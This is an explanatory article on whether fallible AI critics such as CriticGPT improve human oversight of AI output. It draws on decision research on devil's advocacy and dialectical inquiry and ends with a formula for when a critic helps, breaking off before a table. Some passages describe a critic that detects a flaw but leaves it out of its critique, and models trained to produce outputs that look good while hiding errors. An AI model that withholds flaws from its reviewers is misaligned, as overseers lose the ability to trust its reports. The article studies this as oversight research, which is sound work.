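# Using unreliable AI critics to improve human oversight decisions

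## What is an AI critic, and why use one that makes mistakes?

An AI critic is an AI model that reads the output of another AI and states what may be wrong with it. The output can be a computer program, a summary, a plan or an answer to a medical question. A human reviewer reads the output and the criticism, then makes an oversight decision, which is to accept the output, reject it, rate it or escalate it to someone else. In some experiments, a second model, called a judge model, makes this decision instead, and it may react to criticism quite differently from a person.

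Research on critics is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check by themselves. Critics overlook real flaws and report flaws that do not exist, and a human reviewer can rarely tell from the wording of a criticism whether the flaw is real. Researchers therefore need to find out when a fallible critic improves the reviewer's decision and when the reviewer would have done better alone.

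### One review and its four cases

Suppose a programmer asks an AI model for a short Python function that opens a file, given its path (the text giving its location on the disk), but refuses any file outside the folder `/safedir`. Line 12 of the model's answer tests whether the path begins with `/safedir`. A reviewer has to accept or reject this code, and a critic has attached the objection that line 12 is unsafe. An objection here means one specific claim that something is wrong.

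Apart from the line number, which is made up, the objection comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The paper includes it as a sample of the output of CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. The objection is correct. A folder called `/safedir_old` begins with the same characters as the safe folder, so the function would open the files in it. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, could also sit inside the safe folder and lead anywhere. CriticGPT recommended comparing whole folder names instead of characters. That fixes the first problem but not the second, unless the program also traces every link to its target before it compares. A correct objection can therefore come with a suggested fix that needs checking.

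The author model could have written line 12 correctly or incorrectly, and the critic could have flagged it or not, so there are four possible cases.

| | The critic objects to line 12 | The critic does not mention line 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Line 12 is flawed** | True objection: the reviewer has a chance to stop unsafe code | Miss: the flaw gets through unless the reviewer finds it alone |
| **Line 12 is sound** | False alarm: the reviewer loses time, or rejects good code | Correct silence: nothing stands in the way of good code |

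A miss is a real flaw that the critic does not mention, and a false alarm is an objection to something sound. McAleese and colleagues call invented false alarms "hallucinated bugs". The reviewer can see which column of the table applies from whether the critic objected, but has to work out the row by judging whether there is a real flaw.

A critic's precision is the share of its objections that are correct. If it raises 100 objections and 60 of them are correct, its precision is 60%. The base rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that are flawed, whether or not the critic objects to them. Precision depends partly on the base rate, because a critic reviewing mostly sound code has few chances to object correctly and many chances to object wrongly.

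Real criticism is more complicated than the table because a critic usually raises several objections at once. It might object to line 4, which is fine, and miss a bug in line 12, producing both a false alarm and a miss. McAleese and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other offers two minor quibbles and contains no errors. Most reviewers would prefer the first, although the second has better precision. The researchers therefore asked raters to score separately whether a critique caught a particular known bug, whether it left out anything severe, and whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks.

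### Why people need the help

A competent programmer would probably find the hole in line 12 given an hour without interruptions, but much AI output does not get that much attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

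The best current figures on how much AI-written work people still review come from a single software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests (proposed code changes). Over the period, the share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at around half.

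The cause seems to have been the total number of changes. AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same developer in the same month, but the number of pull requests had roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers had grown by half. The code did not visibly get worse, since developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. This is only mildly reassuring, because a hole like the one in line 12 can go unnoticed for years, and until someone finds it, it won't show up in a count of undone changes. He and colleagues also chose a company that was unusually keen on AI, so its figures are a poor guide to the average firm.

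The picture is less stark in public projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open, and found that people still reviewed around 80% of those without detectable AI use and a somewhat smaller share of the AI-assisted ones. But by June 2026, reviewers wrote only 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were common. This is at most suggestive, since a change twice as long does not necessarily need twice as many comments.

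A reviewer may want a critic because they lack time or expertise. Someone who has never come across a symbolic link will not find the second hole in line 12 however long they look. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats this lack of expertise as the normal situation. It describes a model that produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle but may not be apparent at once. The human raters who judge these outputs have less expertise than the model, and so do any AI systems that assist them. AISI wants to know how people can still reach good judgments under these conditions.

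Those judgments also affect later outputs, because developers use them for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. McAleese and colleagues consider the method fundamentally limited by people's ability to evaluate the outputs. If reviewers regularly give full marks to code that tests paths the way line 12 does, the training encourages the model to write more such code. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had already warned that models may learn to produce outputs that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically fail to notice. Individual raters' scattered mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, but training can amplify a blind spot that all the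 raters share.

A critic can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because checking an objection is easier than searching for a problem. Without the objection, the reviewer would have to consider every line and everything that could be wrong with it. The objection lets them instead make a folder called `/safedir_old`, put a file in it, run the function and see whether the file opens. If the objection is wrong, they lose a few minutes, provided that a test exists and they run it. It is harder to check the critic when it raises no objection, because the reviewer has no claim to test and must repeat the whole search.

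### Random error, shared error and withheld objections

When a critic doesn't comment on line 12, the reviewer can't tell why from its output, but the reason matters a good deal to anyone trying to improve the critic.

A critic's mistake may be due to chance. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same critic can flag a line on one run and ignore it on the next. McAleese and colleagues assumed such variation when they had programmers plant bugs in code and confirm that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Running a critic several times and combining the results can catch flaws that a single run would miss, but it also collects the false alarms from every run. A reviewer who keeps only the objections that recur will see fewer false alarms, but will also lose any real flaw that was flagged only once.

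Running the critic repeatedly does not fix correlated errors, where the critic tends to fail on the same cases as the author model or the reviewer. Suppose that both models learned to program from public code in which people routinely test a path by its first characters. If the author model writes the same test and the critic doesn't flag it because it looks normal, ten runs will all miss the flaw. McAleese and colleagues started all their versions of CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. That is a reason to suspect shared blind spots but does not prove them, and CriticGPT did object to the path test in ChatGPT's code. The remedy for correlated errors is a source of judgment with a different history, such as a security specialist, a model trained on other data, or a test of the program on a hostile path. Buying the critic from another company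 may help less than expected if both companies trained on the same public code.

The third possibility is that the critic withholds or slants information it has. Imagine a model that answers "yes" when asked whether a function has a security flaw, but leaves the flaw out of its written critique and discusses variable names instead. Every objection in the critique could be true, giving it perfect precision, and the reviewer would still accept unsafe code. In 2022, OpenAI reported a milder version of this problem. Its models were better at recognising that their own answers were flawed than at describing the flaws, which suggested that they could detect problems they "can't or don't articulate". A model that can't describe a flaw needs better training in explanation. If it can describe the flaw but leaves it out, the developer has to examine what the training rewarded, and can find the omissions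 by comparing the model's yes-or-no verdicts with its written critiques.

Another remedy for withholding is to have a second model challenge the first. AISI's agenda proposes taking two copies of a strong model, encouraging one to point out the flaws in the other's argument, and testing whether people can tell which is right. The challenger gains by exposing whatever the first copy left out. But both copies have the same training and presumably the same gaps, so this arrangement may reduce withholding and still leave both unable to spot the problem in line 12.

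### Attacking a proposal or replacing it

Long before AI critics existed, management researchers studied how organisations could build disagreement into their decisions. Two of their methods also appear in work on AI.

In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to attack a proposal and need not offer an alternative. Given the function, the advocate argues that the reviewer should reject it because line 12 lets in `/safedir_old`, links can lead out of the folder, and nobody has tested either case. The advocate would have attacked a flawless function too, so the reviewer can learn only from the content of the attack, not from the fact that there is one. An ordinary critic is free to raise no objection, so when it does object, that is at least weak evidence of a flaw.

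Dialectical inquiry sets the proposal against a counter-proposal based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. The function in the example assumes that no attacker controls the names of folders or the links inside them. A counter-proposal would assume that an attacker controls both. It might replace free-form paths with a fixed list of permitted files for users to choose from. The reviewer hears the case for each design and can adopt either or combine them. They have more to read than under devil's advocacy, but they also learn what the first design assumed. CriticGPT's comment on the path test falls between the two methods, since CriticGPT proposed a repair but kept the original design.

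### What a critic can do to the reviewer's judgment

Whichever form the criticism takes, a person has to weigh it, and they can go wrong in several ways. Anchoring happens when an answer or verdict the reviewer has already seen pulls their judgment towards it. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and so doing worse than they would have alone. Under-reliance means disregarding the AI when it is right. False reassurance occurs when a reviewer looks less carefully, or grows more confident, because the critic found nothing or agreed with them. The goal is complementarity, in which the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone.

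AISI's agenda treats the balance between these failures as an open research problem, including whether people who rate a stronger model with help from weak AI systems tend to ignore that help or follow it slavishly. It measures both failures against the helper's accuracy, so the same behaviour can be sensible with one critic and a failure with another. Accepting every objection is close to ideal when 95% of the critic's objections are correct, and wasteful when only 20% are. Reviewers seldom know which kind of critic they have. The same reviewer may also make both mistakes in one afternoon, dismissing the correct objection to line 12 because the last three were false alarms, then approving the next function unread because the critic had no comment on it.

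## What did experiments with devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry find?

Dialectical inquiry began as a way for managers to examine the assumptions behind plans that other people had written for them. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), the management researcher Richard Mason wrote that a planning technique should expose these assumptions so that management can reconsider them, and should suggest new and more relevant ones. He thought that existing techniques often failed to do this. Mason tried the dialectical approach on strategic planning at the company RMK Abrasives and reported that it did reveal assumptions.

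Ten years later, in *Assumptional Analysis* (1979), Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann made the idea more systematic with a procedure for uncovering the key assumptions behind a policy, analysing their effect and then challenging them. In *On Strategic Assumption-Making* (1979), Mitroff and Emshoff argued that conflict is central to solving ill-structured, "messy" problems, and that well-structured problems need a very different method. Reviewing AI output involves both kinds of problem. For example, a test can answer in a minute the well-structured question of whether the Python function from the previous section opens a file in `/safedir_old`. It is a messier problem to decide whether the program should accept free-form paths at all, because the answer depends on who will use it and what they might try.

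Researchers usually compared the two methods with the "expert approach", in which staff experts prepare an analysis and a proposal, and the decision-maker uses them without hearing a challenge. A reviewer who reads an AI's output without a critic is in a similar position.

Dialectical inquiry requires a counter-proposal, and a good one takes far more work than the list of objections used in devil's advocacy. In *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning*, Cosier (1981) accepted that several field studies supported dialectical inquiry but found this evidence inconclusive. Cosier suggested that devil's advocacy might bring the same benefits without anyone having to specify an alternative. Developers of AI critics face the same choice between having a critic only point out the flaw and having it also write a different solution.

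### Forecasts with a right answer

A company can follow only one strategy at a time, so nobody learns how the rejected one would have turned out. Many experimenters therefore switched to forecasting, using multiple-cue probability learning, in which participants repeatedly predict a number from several imperfect clues. *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) compared the three methods by participants' prediction performance.

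In a simplified version, a participant might forecast a firm's sales from its advertising, its prices and the number of its competitors. An expert argues in a report that advertising matters most. Under the expert approach, the participant reads only this report. Under devil's advocacy, they also read a critique of it, and under dialectical inquiry, they also read a second report, which argues that the number of competitors matters most. The researcher made up the rule that produces the sales figures, so they can measure the error in every forecast.

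The researcher can also decide whether the expert is right, which makes this design the closest older parallel to a fallible critic. If advertising matters most, an attack on the report is a false alarm and can only do harm. If competitors matter most, the second report contains the right answer. If prices matter most, both reports are wrong, so dialectical inquiry leaves the participant with two wrong answers to choose between, while devil's advocacy only casts doubt on one.

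Averaging over these situations can hide the effects of a counter-report. Suppose participants who read only the expert's report miss by 5% when the expert is right and by 15% when the expert is wrong, while those who also read a counter-report miss by 9% and 11%. If the two situations are equally common, both groups miss by 10% on average. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the counter-report made no difference, even though it increased errors when the expert was right and reduced them when the expert was wrong.

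The numbers above are invented, but *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (Cosier, 1980) reports a result that may be similar. The experiment compared the two methods in three decision-making contexts and at three levels of goal difficulty. The methods did not differ significantly over all contexts, but context appeared to be an important factor in performance under dialectical inquiry. This could be because a counter-proposal helps in some contexts and misleads in others, though the result does not prove this. The order in which participants met the contexts also mattered, which makes the differences harder to interpret.

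Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, raised serious questions about how researchers had put the two methods into practice. Results from the forecasting task had been equivocal, and their own results suggested that the order in which participants received the material might matter. For instance, if a participant reads the expert's report first and the counter-report last, dialectical inquiry may appear to work better only because the second report is fresher in memory. The forecasting task has a right answer, which is a useful feature, but this criticism makes the experiments a shaky basis for ranking the two methods.

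### Recommendations for a company

In other experiments, which were closer to real planning, participants read a case about an organisation and made recommendations. The experimenters then judged the quality of the recommendations or counted the options participants had considered.

In *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, Cosier and Aplin (1980) randomly assigned 32 planners from United Way of America, a network of charities, to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions. Each planner wrote a report on the same case. The reports from the dialectical-inquiry condition were generally worse than the others. For example, judges rated the degree of risk taken in the devil's-advocacy reports as significantly more appropriate. The participants were professionals, which is rare in this literature, but an even split would put only eight in each condition,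 so a few unusually good or bad planners could produce a difference.

Of these experiments, the most useful for AI critics is probably Schwenk's *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), because it measured how strongly an expert's report influenced the final decision. Participants worked on a company case using the expert approach, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, with the material either in writing or on videotape. Others had no planning aid. Devil's advocacy reduced the expert report's effect on participants' final recommendations, but dialectical inquiry did not. In the previous section's terms, devil's advocacy weakened anchoring. This may be because dialectical inquiry presents a counter-proposal and leaves the expert's plan as one of two options, while devil's advocacy gives the reader reasons to reject the plan.

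Relying less on an expert's recommendation improves a decision only if the recommendation is bad. If criticism moves a reviewer away from a correct recommendation, the decision gets worse, but an experimenter who measures only how far the decision is from the expert's report would still record a success.

Schwenk also found that the aids could narrow people's thinking. Participants who read the written devil's advocacy came up with more strategic alternatives than those who read the written expert report or the written dialectical inquiry. But they came up with fewer alternatives for the company's functional areas, such as marketing or production, than participants who had no aid. The videotaped expert report and the videotaped dialectical inquiry also reduced the number of functional alternatives. A critique directs attention to the points it raises, and the reader may then spend less time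 on everything else. This would be a serious side effect for an AI critic, because people may spend less time looking for the flaws it missed.

Participants in Schwenk's study made their recommendations individually. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in groups, and replaced the expert approach with consensus, in which members discuss the case and try to agree without a formal challenger. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) then ran a longer laboratory study with middle managers on a fast career track, *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*. Groups that used either form of structured conflict made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported more rethinking of their own assumptions and recommendations. The two forms of structured conflict did not differ.

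Experience with the approaches helped the managers make better decisions, re-evaluate more critically, react more positively and finish in less time. A study that introduces people to a method and tests them on it in the same hour may therefore underestimate the method. The same applies to studies of AI critics, although reviewers who practise with a bad critic may mainly learn to ignore it.

*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) tested groups that communicated face to face or by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate again did better than groups that used dialectical inquiry or an expert's proposal. They developed and considered more solutions and chose a better recommendation. Communicating by computer also led groups to consider more solutions, but those groups needed more rounds of voting to agree.

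### Fifty years of results together

Experiments this small can easily contradict each other by chance, and reviewers disagreed about what they showed overall. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, tried to settle one such dispute by combining the results statistically, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. The choice of method can easily produce such a disagreement. If ten small experiments all slightly favour devil's advocacy but none reaches statistical significance, a reviewer who counts significant results will report no difference, while a meta-analyst who pools the data may find a clear one.

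Schwenk published a second meta-analysis in 1990. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) cite it for the conclusion that techniques such as devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry raise the quality of group decisions. They caution that these techniques also impose a structure on the discussion, which may explain the improvement. A group that has to list its assumptions and answer questions about them might improve its plan even if the challenger contributes nothing worthwhile.

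In the broadest survey, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019), Fjermestad counted 52 studies in the fifty years since Mason's. Case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. This may be partly because a case study of a single company cannot show what its managers would have decided without the debate, so a method that felt productive is likely to get credit. Most groups in the experiments also consisted of students, while those in the case and field studies consisted mostly of practising managers. Fjermestad adds that the case and field studies clearly involved leadership, which was absent from the experiments.

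Fjermestad found that results also depended on whether people participated actively or passively. A manager who helps build the counter-plan has to work out its assumptions, and may learn more that way than by reading the finished text. Someone who receives a written critique from an AI is much closer to a passive participant. Mason's success at RMK Abrasives is therefore weak evidence for an AI critic that gives its reviewer a counter-proposal. The experimental results, which slightly favour devil's advocacy, are more relevant to that reviewer's situation.

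### The price of being challenged

People who argue over a decision may like it less afterwards. In the 1989 study of middle managers, groups that used structured conflict made better decisions than consensus groups, but their members accepted those decisions less. This matters in a company because the managers who dislike a strategy may be the ones who have to carry it out.

In the 1984 experiment, by contrast, participants who received devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry were more satisfied with the process than those who received only the expert's report. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things and used different comparisons. A person may well prefer hearing two sides to hearing one and still feel less attached to the outcome than someone whose group talked until everyone agreed.

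Low acceptance may matter less in an oversight decision. A reviewer who approves a function after reading three objections doesn't need to be enthusiastic about it, and some remaining doubt could be useful if it leads them to run one more test. The extra time is a more serious concern. In the 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups whose members disagreed at the start talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups whose members agreed. A company whose reviewers already skip a third of all code changes would have to make time for this.

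### Does the challenger have to mean it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that a devil's advocate, who is playing a role, is a poor substitute for a person who really disagrees. Nemeth's *Minority Influence Theory* (2010) summarises decades of research on people who hold a minority view. They make others search for more information and consider more options, and they stimulate divergent thinking "even when they are wrong". On this account, dissenters are valuable mainly for their effect on how others think, and less for persuading them.

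Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a role-played devil's advocate has the same effect as a sincere dissenter. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had seemed to make people think of more support for their original view, but the participants had not known what the advocate really believed. The new experiment therefore included one advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position, one who was known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The researchers compared the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced and found that a sincere minority was more effective than all three kinds of advocate.

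One explanation for the weakness of role-play is that listeners sensibly discount it, because an assigned advocate would attack any proposal, good or bad. This explains why an advocate whose opinion is unknown has little effect. It works less well for an advocate known to believe the assigned argument, who gives listeners the same evidence of real disagreement as a sincere dissenter. Perhaps the assignment itself makes people treat the argument as an exercise to get through.

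*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result from 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same alternative from the start, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers examined whether the groups sought information that supported the alternative they already preferred. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people become less sure of themselves when a colleague who wasn't told to disagree has reached another conclusion.

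The two kinds of dissent may also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Over several decisions, this tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and an assigned advocate, possibly because the role gives a member who already has doubts permission to keep raising them.

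Effort may explain part of the difference between sincere and assigned dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company that decides which stock to buy and then requires a memo explaining why the decision is wrong. The writer spends several days on the memo and must defend it against questions. Nemeth says the result is "like a clone of authentic dissent" and contrasts it with playing devil's advocate for ten minutes. This is an anecdote about one company, but it suggests that assigned dissent can still work if somebody has to think it through.

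It is unclear what sincerity would mean for an AI critic. The nearest equivalent may be the freedom to approve the output, which a model instructed to attack everything lacks. Reviewers would have to be told whether the critic had this freedom, and believe it. The experiments with people give some reason to expect a critic with this freedom to have more influence, but they do not show that people treat a machine's objection like a colleague's.

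### Does the challenger have to be right?

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues came closest to testing what a mistaken objection does to a decision with a known answer. In their 2006 experiment, they asked groups of three students to choose one of four candidates for a job as a long-distance airline pilot. The full file contained ten facts about each candidate and made C clearly the best. Of 71 other students who read the full file, 62 chose C.

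Each group member, however, received only part of the file. All three saw every good point of the weaker candidates, but the researchers divided those candidates' bad points and most of C's good points among the members. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because group members can see which option is best only if they pool their information.

| | Full file | What each member saw |
|---|---|---|
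| **Candidate C** | 7 good points, 3 bad | 3 good points, 3 bad |
| **Candidates A, B and D** | 4 good points, 6 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |

The members memorised their facts, each wrote down which candidate they preferred, and the experimenter then collected the sheets. The researchers used these preferences to form the groups. In some groups, all three members preferred the same weaker candidate. In others, they disagreed but nobody preferred C. In a third set, they disagreed and one member preferred C. The groups knew that one candidate was clearly the best, that each member had some information the others lacked, and that their decision had to be unanimous.

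Of the 28 groups that started in agreement, 2 (7%) chose C, the correct candidate. Among the groups that started in disagreement, 12 of 46 (26%) chose C when no member had favoured it, and 26 of 42 (62%) did when one member had. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three wanted different candidates. All 19 groups in which every member had the full file chose C.

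A dissenter who was wrong still helped, though much less than one who was right. Recordings of the discussions suggest that disagreement helped by bringing out more of the facts. Groups that agreed mentioned 54% of the available facts, and one of them compared preferences and chose the shared favourite without mentioning any facts. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% and returned to the facts more than twice as often. Even when nobody favoured C, groups that disagreed mentioned more of the facts about C (58%, against 46% in groups that agreed), and this extra discussion statistically accounted for their better results. A member who defends B against A has a reason to mention A's hidden weaknesses, and once the favourites start to look bad, the group reconsiders C.

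The evidence that mistaken dissent helps is fairly thin. If one fewer of the 46 groups had found the right pilot, the difference from the groups that agreed would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. Earlier results were mixed. Stasser and Titus, who introduced the hidden-profile task in 1985, found that groups with conflicting preferences did no better than groups in agreement (12% against 24% correct). In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and colleagues, groups with a single dissenter were right only 5% of the time. Half of the groups in which all three members disagreed were right, but there were only three candidates, so one member of each of these groups had favoured the correct one from the start. The 2006 experiment included a fourth candidate to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who was right.

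A more serious limitation for anyone designing an AI critic is that every group that started in agreement had agreed on the wrong candidate, so disagreement could only help or change nothing. No group started out agreeing on C and then faced a dissenter who argued for B. If this were code review, the researchers would have tested mistaken objections only on flawed functions, where even a wrong objection may send the reviewer back to the code and lead them to the real bug. They would not have tested how the same objection affects the review of a sound function, which is the more common case if most functions are sound.

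The groups could also gain from talking in a way that a single reviewer can't, because their members already held the missing facts and needed only a reason to mention them. A mistaken objection can prompt people to use knowledge they already have, but it can't give them new knowledge. For example, a reviewer who has never heard of symbolic links won't think of them because a critic wrongly complained about line 4.

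### Asking people to consider the opposite

If the benefit comes from making people think again, a challenger may not be necessary. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran one experiment on how people take in new evidence on social issues, where they tend to accept findings that suit them and look for flaws in the rest, and another on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality.

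The researchers prompted participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to do so or by giving them material that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The instruction to be fair probably does little because most people think they are already being fair, whereas considering the opposite gives them something specific to do.

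A reviewer could use the same technique on the Python function. "Check this carefully" corresponds to the instruction to be fair. "Assume that this function has let an attacker read a file outside the folder, and work out which path they used" makes the reviewer look for `/safedir_old`. This prompt adds only a sentence to the review page and cannot raise a false alarm about a particular line, although it may make some reviewers too suspicious of sound code. An AI critic should therefore have to beat a reviewer given such a prompt, not only an unaided one. Like mistaken dissent, the prompt is limited by what the reviewer already knows, so a good critic's advantage over the prompt should be largest where the reviewer lacks the expertise to imagine how the output could fail.

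### From boardrooms to AI review

The experiments moderately support having someone challenge a recommendation. When the decision-maker only reads the material, they support a direct attack somewhat more than a full counter-proposal. Schwenk found that an attack weakened the influence of an expert's report, which is especially relevant here because a fluent AI answer is likely to act as an anchor in the same way. Later researchers have given the advocate's role to language models, so this can be tested directly.

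The main obstacle to applying the older results to AI oversight is their outcome measures. Most of the case studies measured the rated quality of a plan or the number of alternatives people considered, whereas a person overseeing an AI usually has to decide whether a particular output contains a particular error. A programmer can find a bug without considering any alternative designs, and may still miss it after a critique prompts them to consider several. Ratings of a strategic plan also depend on what the judges think a good plan looks like, and judges may give credit for visible deliberation even if it didn't improve the decision.

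To test whether a critic helps with oversight, an experimenter would need sound and flawed outputs, with correct and mistaken objections to them, and would have to record how often people accepted the output in each case. The forecasting experiments were well suited to this because the researchers controlled what was true, but problems with the task and the order of presentation make their results hard to build on.

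Another difference is that a United Way planner met one devil's advocate in one case and had no track record to judge them by. Someone who reviews AI-written code may read dozens of critiques a week from the same model, and will soon form an opinion of how often it is right. After twenty false alarms, the reviewer may no longer reconsider when the model objects, even if the objection is correct.

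## When should a critic that is often wrong help at all?

A critic that is usually wrong can still help a reviewer who checks its objections, but it can do harm if the reviewer searches less carefully where it raises none. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these two effects trade off.

A reviewer has to accept or reject 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are flawed. Working alone, they catch 25 of the flawed ones. They then get a critic that objects to 80% of the flawed outputs and 20% of the sound ones, which makes 40 correct objections and 190 false alarms. Its precision is 40 out of 230, or about 17%.

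Suppose the reviewer checks every objection and confirms 90% of the true ones, finding 36 flaws. If they search the remaining outputs as carefully as before, they also find half of the 10 flaws the critic missed. The total is 41 flaws instead of 25, even though about five in every six objections were wrong.

If the critic instead flags only 30% of the flaws, with as many false alarms as before, the reviewer confirms 13.5 of its 15 true objections (fractions are averages over many such batches). If they stay careful, they also find 17.5 of the 35 flaws it missed, for a total of 31. But if they trust the critic's silence so much that they catch only 10% of the flaws it missed, their total is 17, which is fewer than they would have found alone.

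The stronger critic carries no such risk in this example, because even a reviewer who accepted every unflagged output unread would catch 36 flaws. When the reviewer confirms 90% of true objections, any critic that flags more than about 56% of the flaws also avoids the risk, since 90% of 56% is roughly the half that the reviewer would catch alone.

### A gain and a loss

A short formula covers all of these cases. It needs five quantities:

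- *h* is the critic's hit rate, the share of flaws it objects to.
- *c* is the share of those true objections that the reviewer confirms.
- *u* is the share of the same flaws that the reviewer would have caught alone.
- *v*₀ is the share of the flaws the critic misses that the reviewer would have caught alone.
- *v* is the share of those missed flaws that the reviewer catches with the critic present.

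Without the critic, the reviewer catches a share *hu* + (1 − *h*)*v*₀ of all flaws. With it, they catch *hc* + (1 − *h*)*v*. Subtracting one from the other gives the critic's effect:

change in share of flaws caught = *h*(*c* − *u*) − (1 − *h*)(*v*₀ − *v*)

The first term is the gain on flaws that the critic flags, and the second is the loss on flaws that it misses. For the weak critic, the gain is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.12, or 6 of the 50 flaws. If *v* drops from 50% to 10%, the loss is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, or 14 flaws, so the reviewer catches 25 + 6 − 14 = 17 flaws instead of 25. The critic breaks even when the loss is also 0.12, which happens at a *v* of about 33%. It therefore does harm only if the reviewer, who used to catch half of the flaws it misses, now catches fewer than about a third of them.

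False alarms can lower *c*, even though they do not appear in the formula. If a reviewer worn down by 190 false alarms confirms only half of the true objections, *c* equals *u* and even the strong critic adds nothing. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may do better than the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare.

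*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses a similar equation for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In its example, which uses made-up but realistic numbers, 90% of cancers are easy to spot, and the people reading the X-rays miss 18.9% of all cancers. If the software misses a tenth as many easy cancers as before, the readers' miss rate falls only to 18.7%, because they find most easy cancers whether or not the software marks them. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. The developer of a critic should likewise focus on flaws that reviewers are much more likely to catch when the critic objects, even if those flaws are a small minority.

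### Averages that hide both effects

The same calculation works with real data. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three likely answers from a model called Sonnet. The model gave advice rather than criticism, but the formula still applies if *h* is the share of questions the model gets right on its own, which was 65.3%.

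On the questions Sonnet got right, people who saw its suggestions were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. On those it got wrong, they were 16.1 points less accurate (20.6% against 36.7%). Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the suggestions added 0.653 × 7.3 = 4.8 points to overall accuracy and subtracted 0.347 × 16.1 = 5.6 points. Overall accuracy therefore fell by only 0.8 points, from 62.5% to 61.7%, which on its own would suggest that the help made almost no difference.

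In another condition, a Gemini model split each question into parts and filled in many of the answers. People again did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, but this time they scored 2 points higher overall. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the help caused the changes.

A tool may also help some reviewers and harm others. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 readers examined the same 180 breast X-rays with and without marks from detection software. The original study found no significant average effect. In the reanalysis, the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with the software, but the six best readers caught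 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones.

That second result depends on six people and on groups the researchers defined after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive. But it fits the formula, because a skilled reviewer has a high *u* and a high *v*₀, and so gains less from objections and loses more by relaxing.

### Why rare flaws make most objections false

If *b* is the base rate of flawed outputs, *h* is the share of flawed outputs that the critic flags, and *f* is the share of sound outputs that it flags, precision is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The table applies this formula to the strong critic, with *h* = 80% and *f* = 20% in every row.

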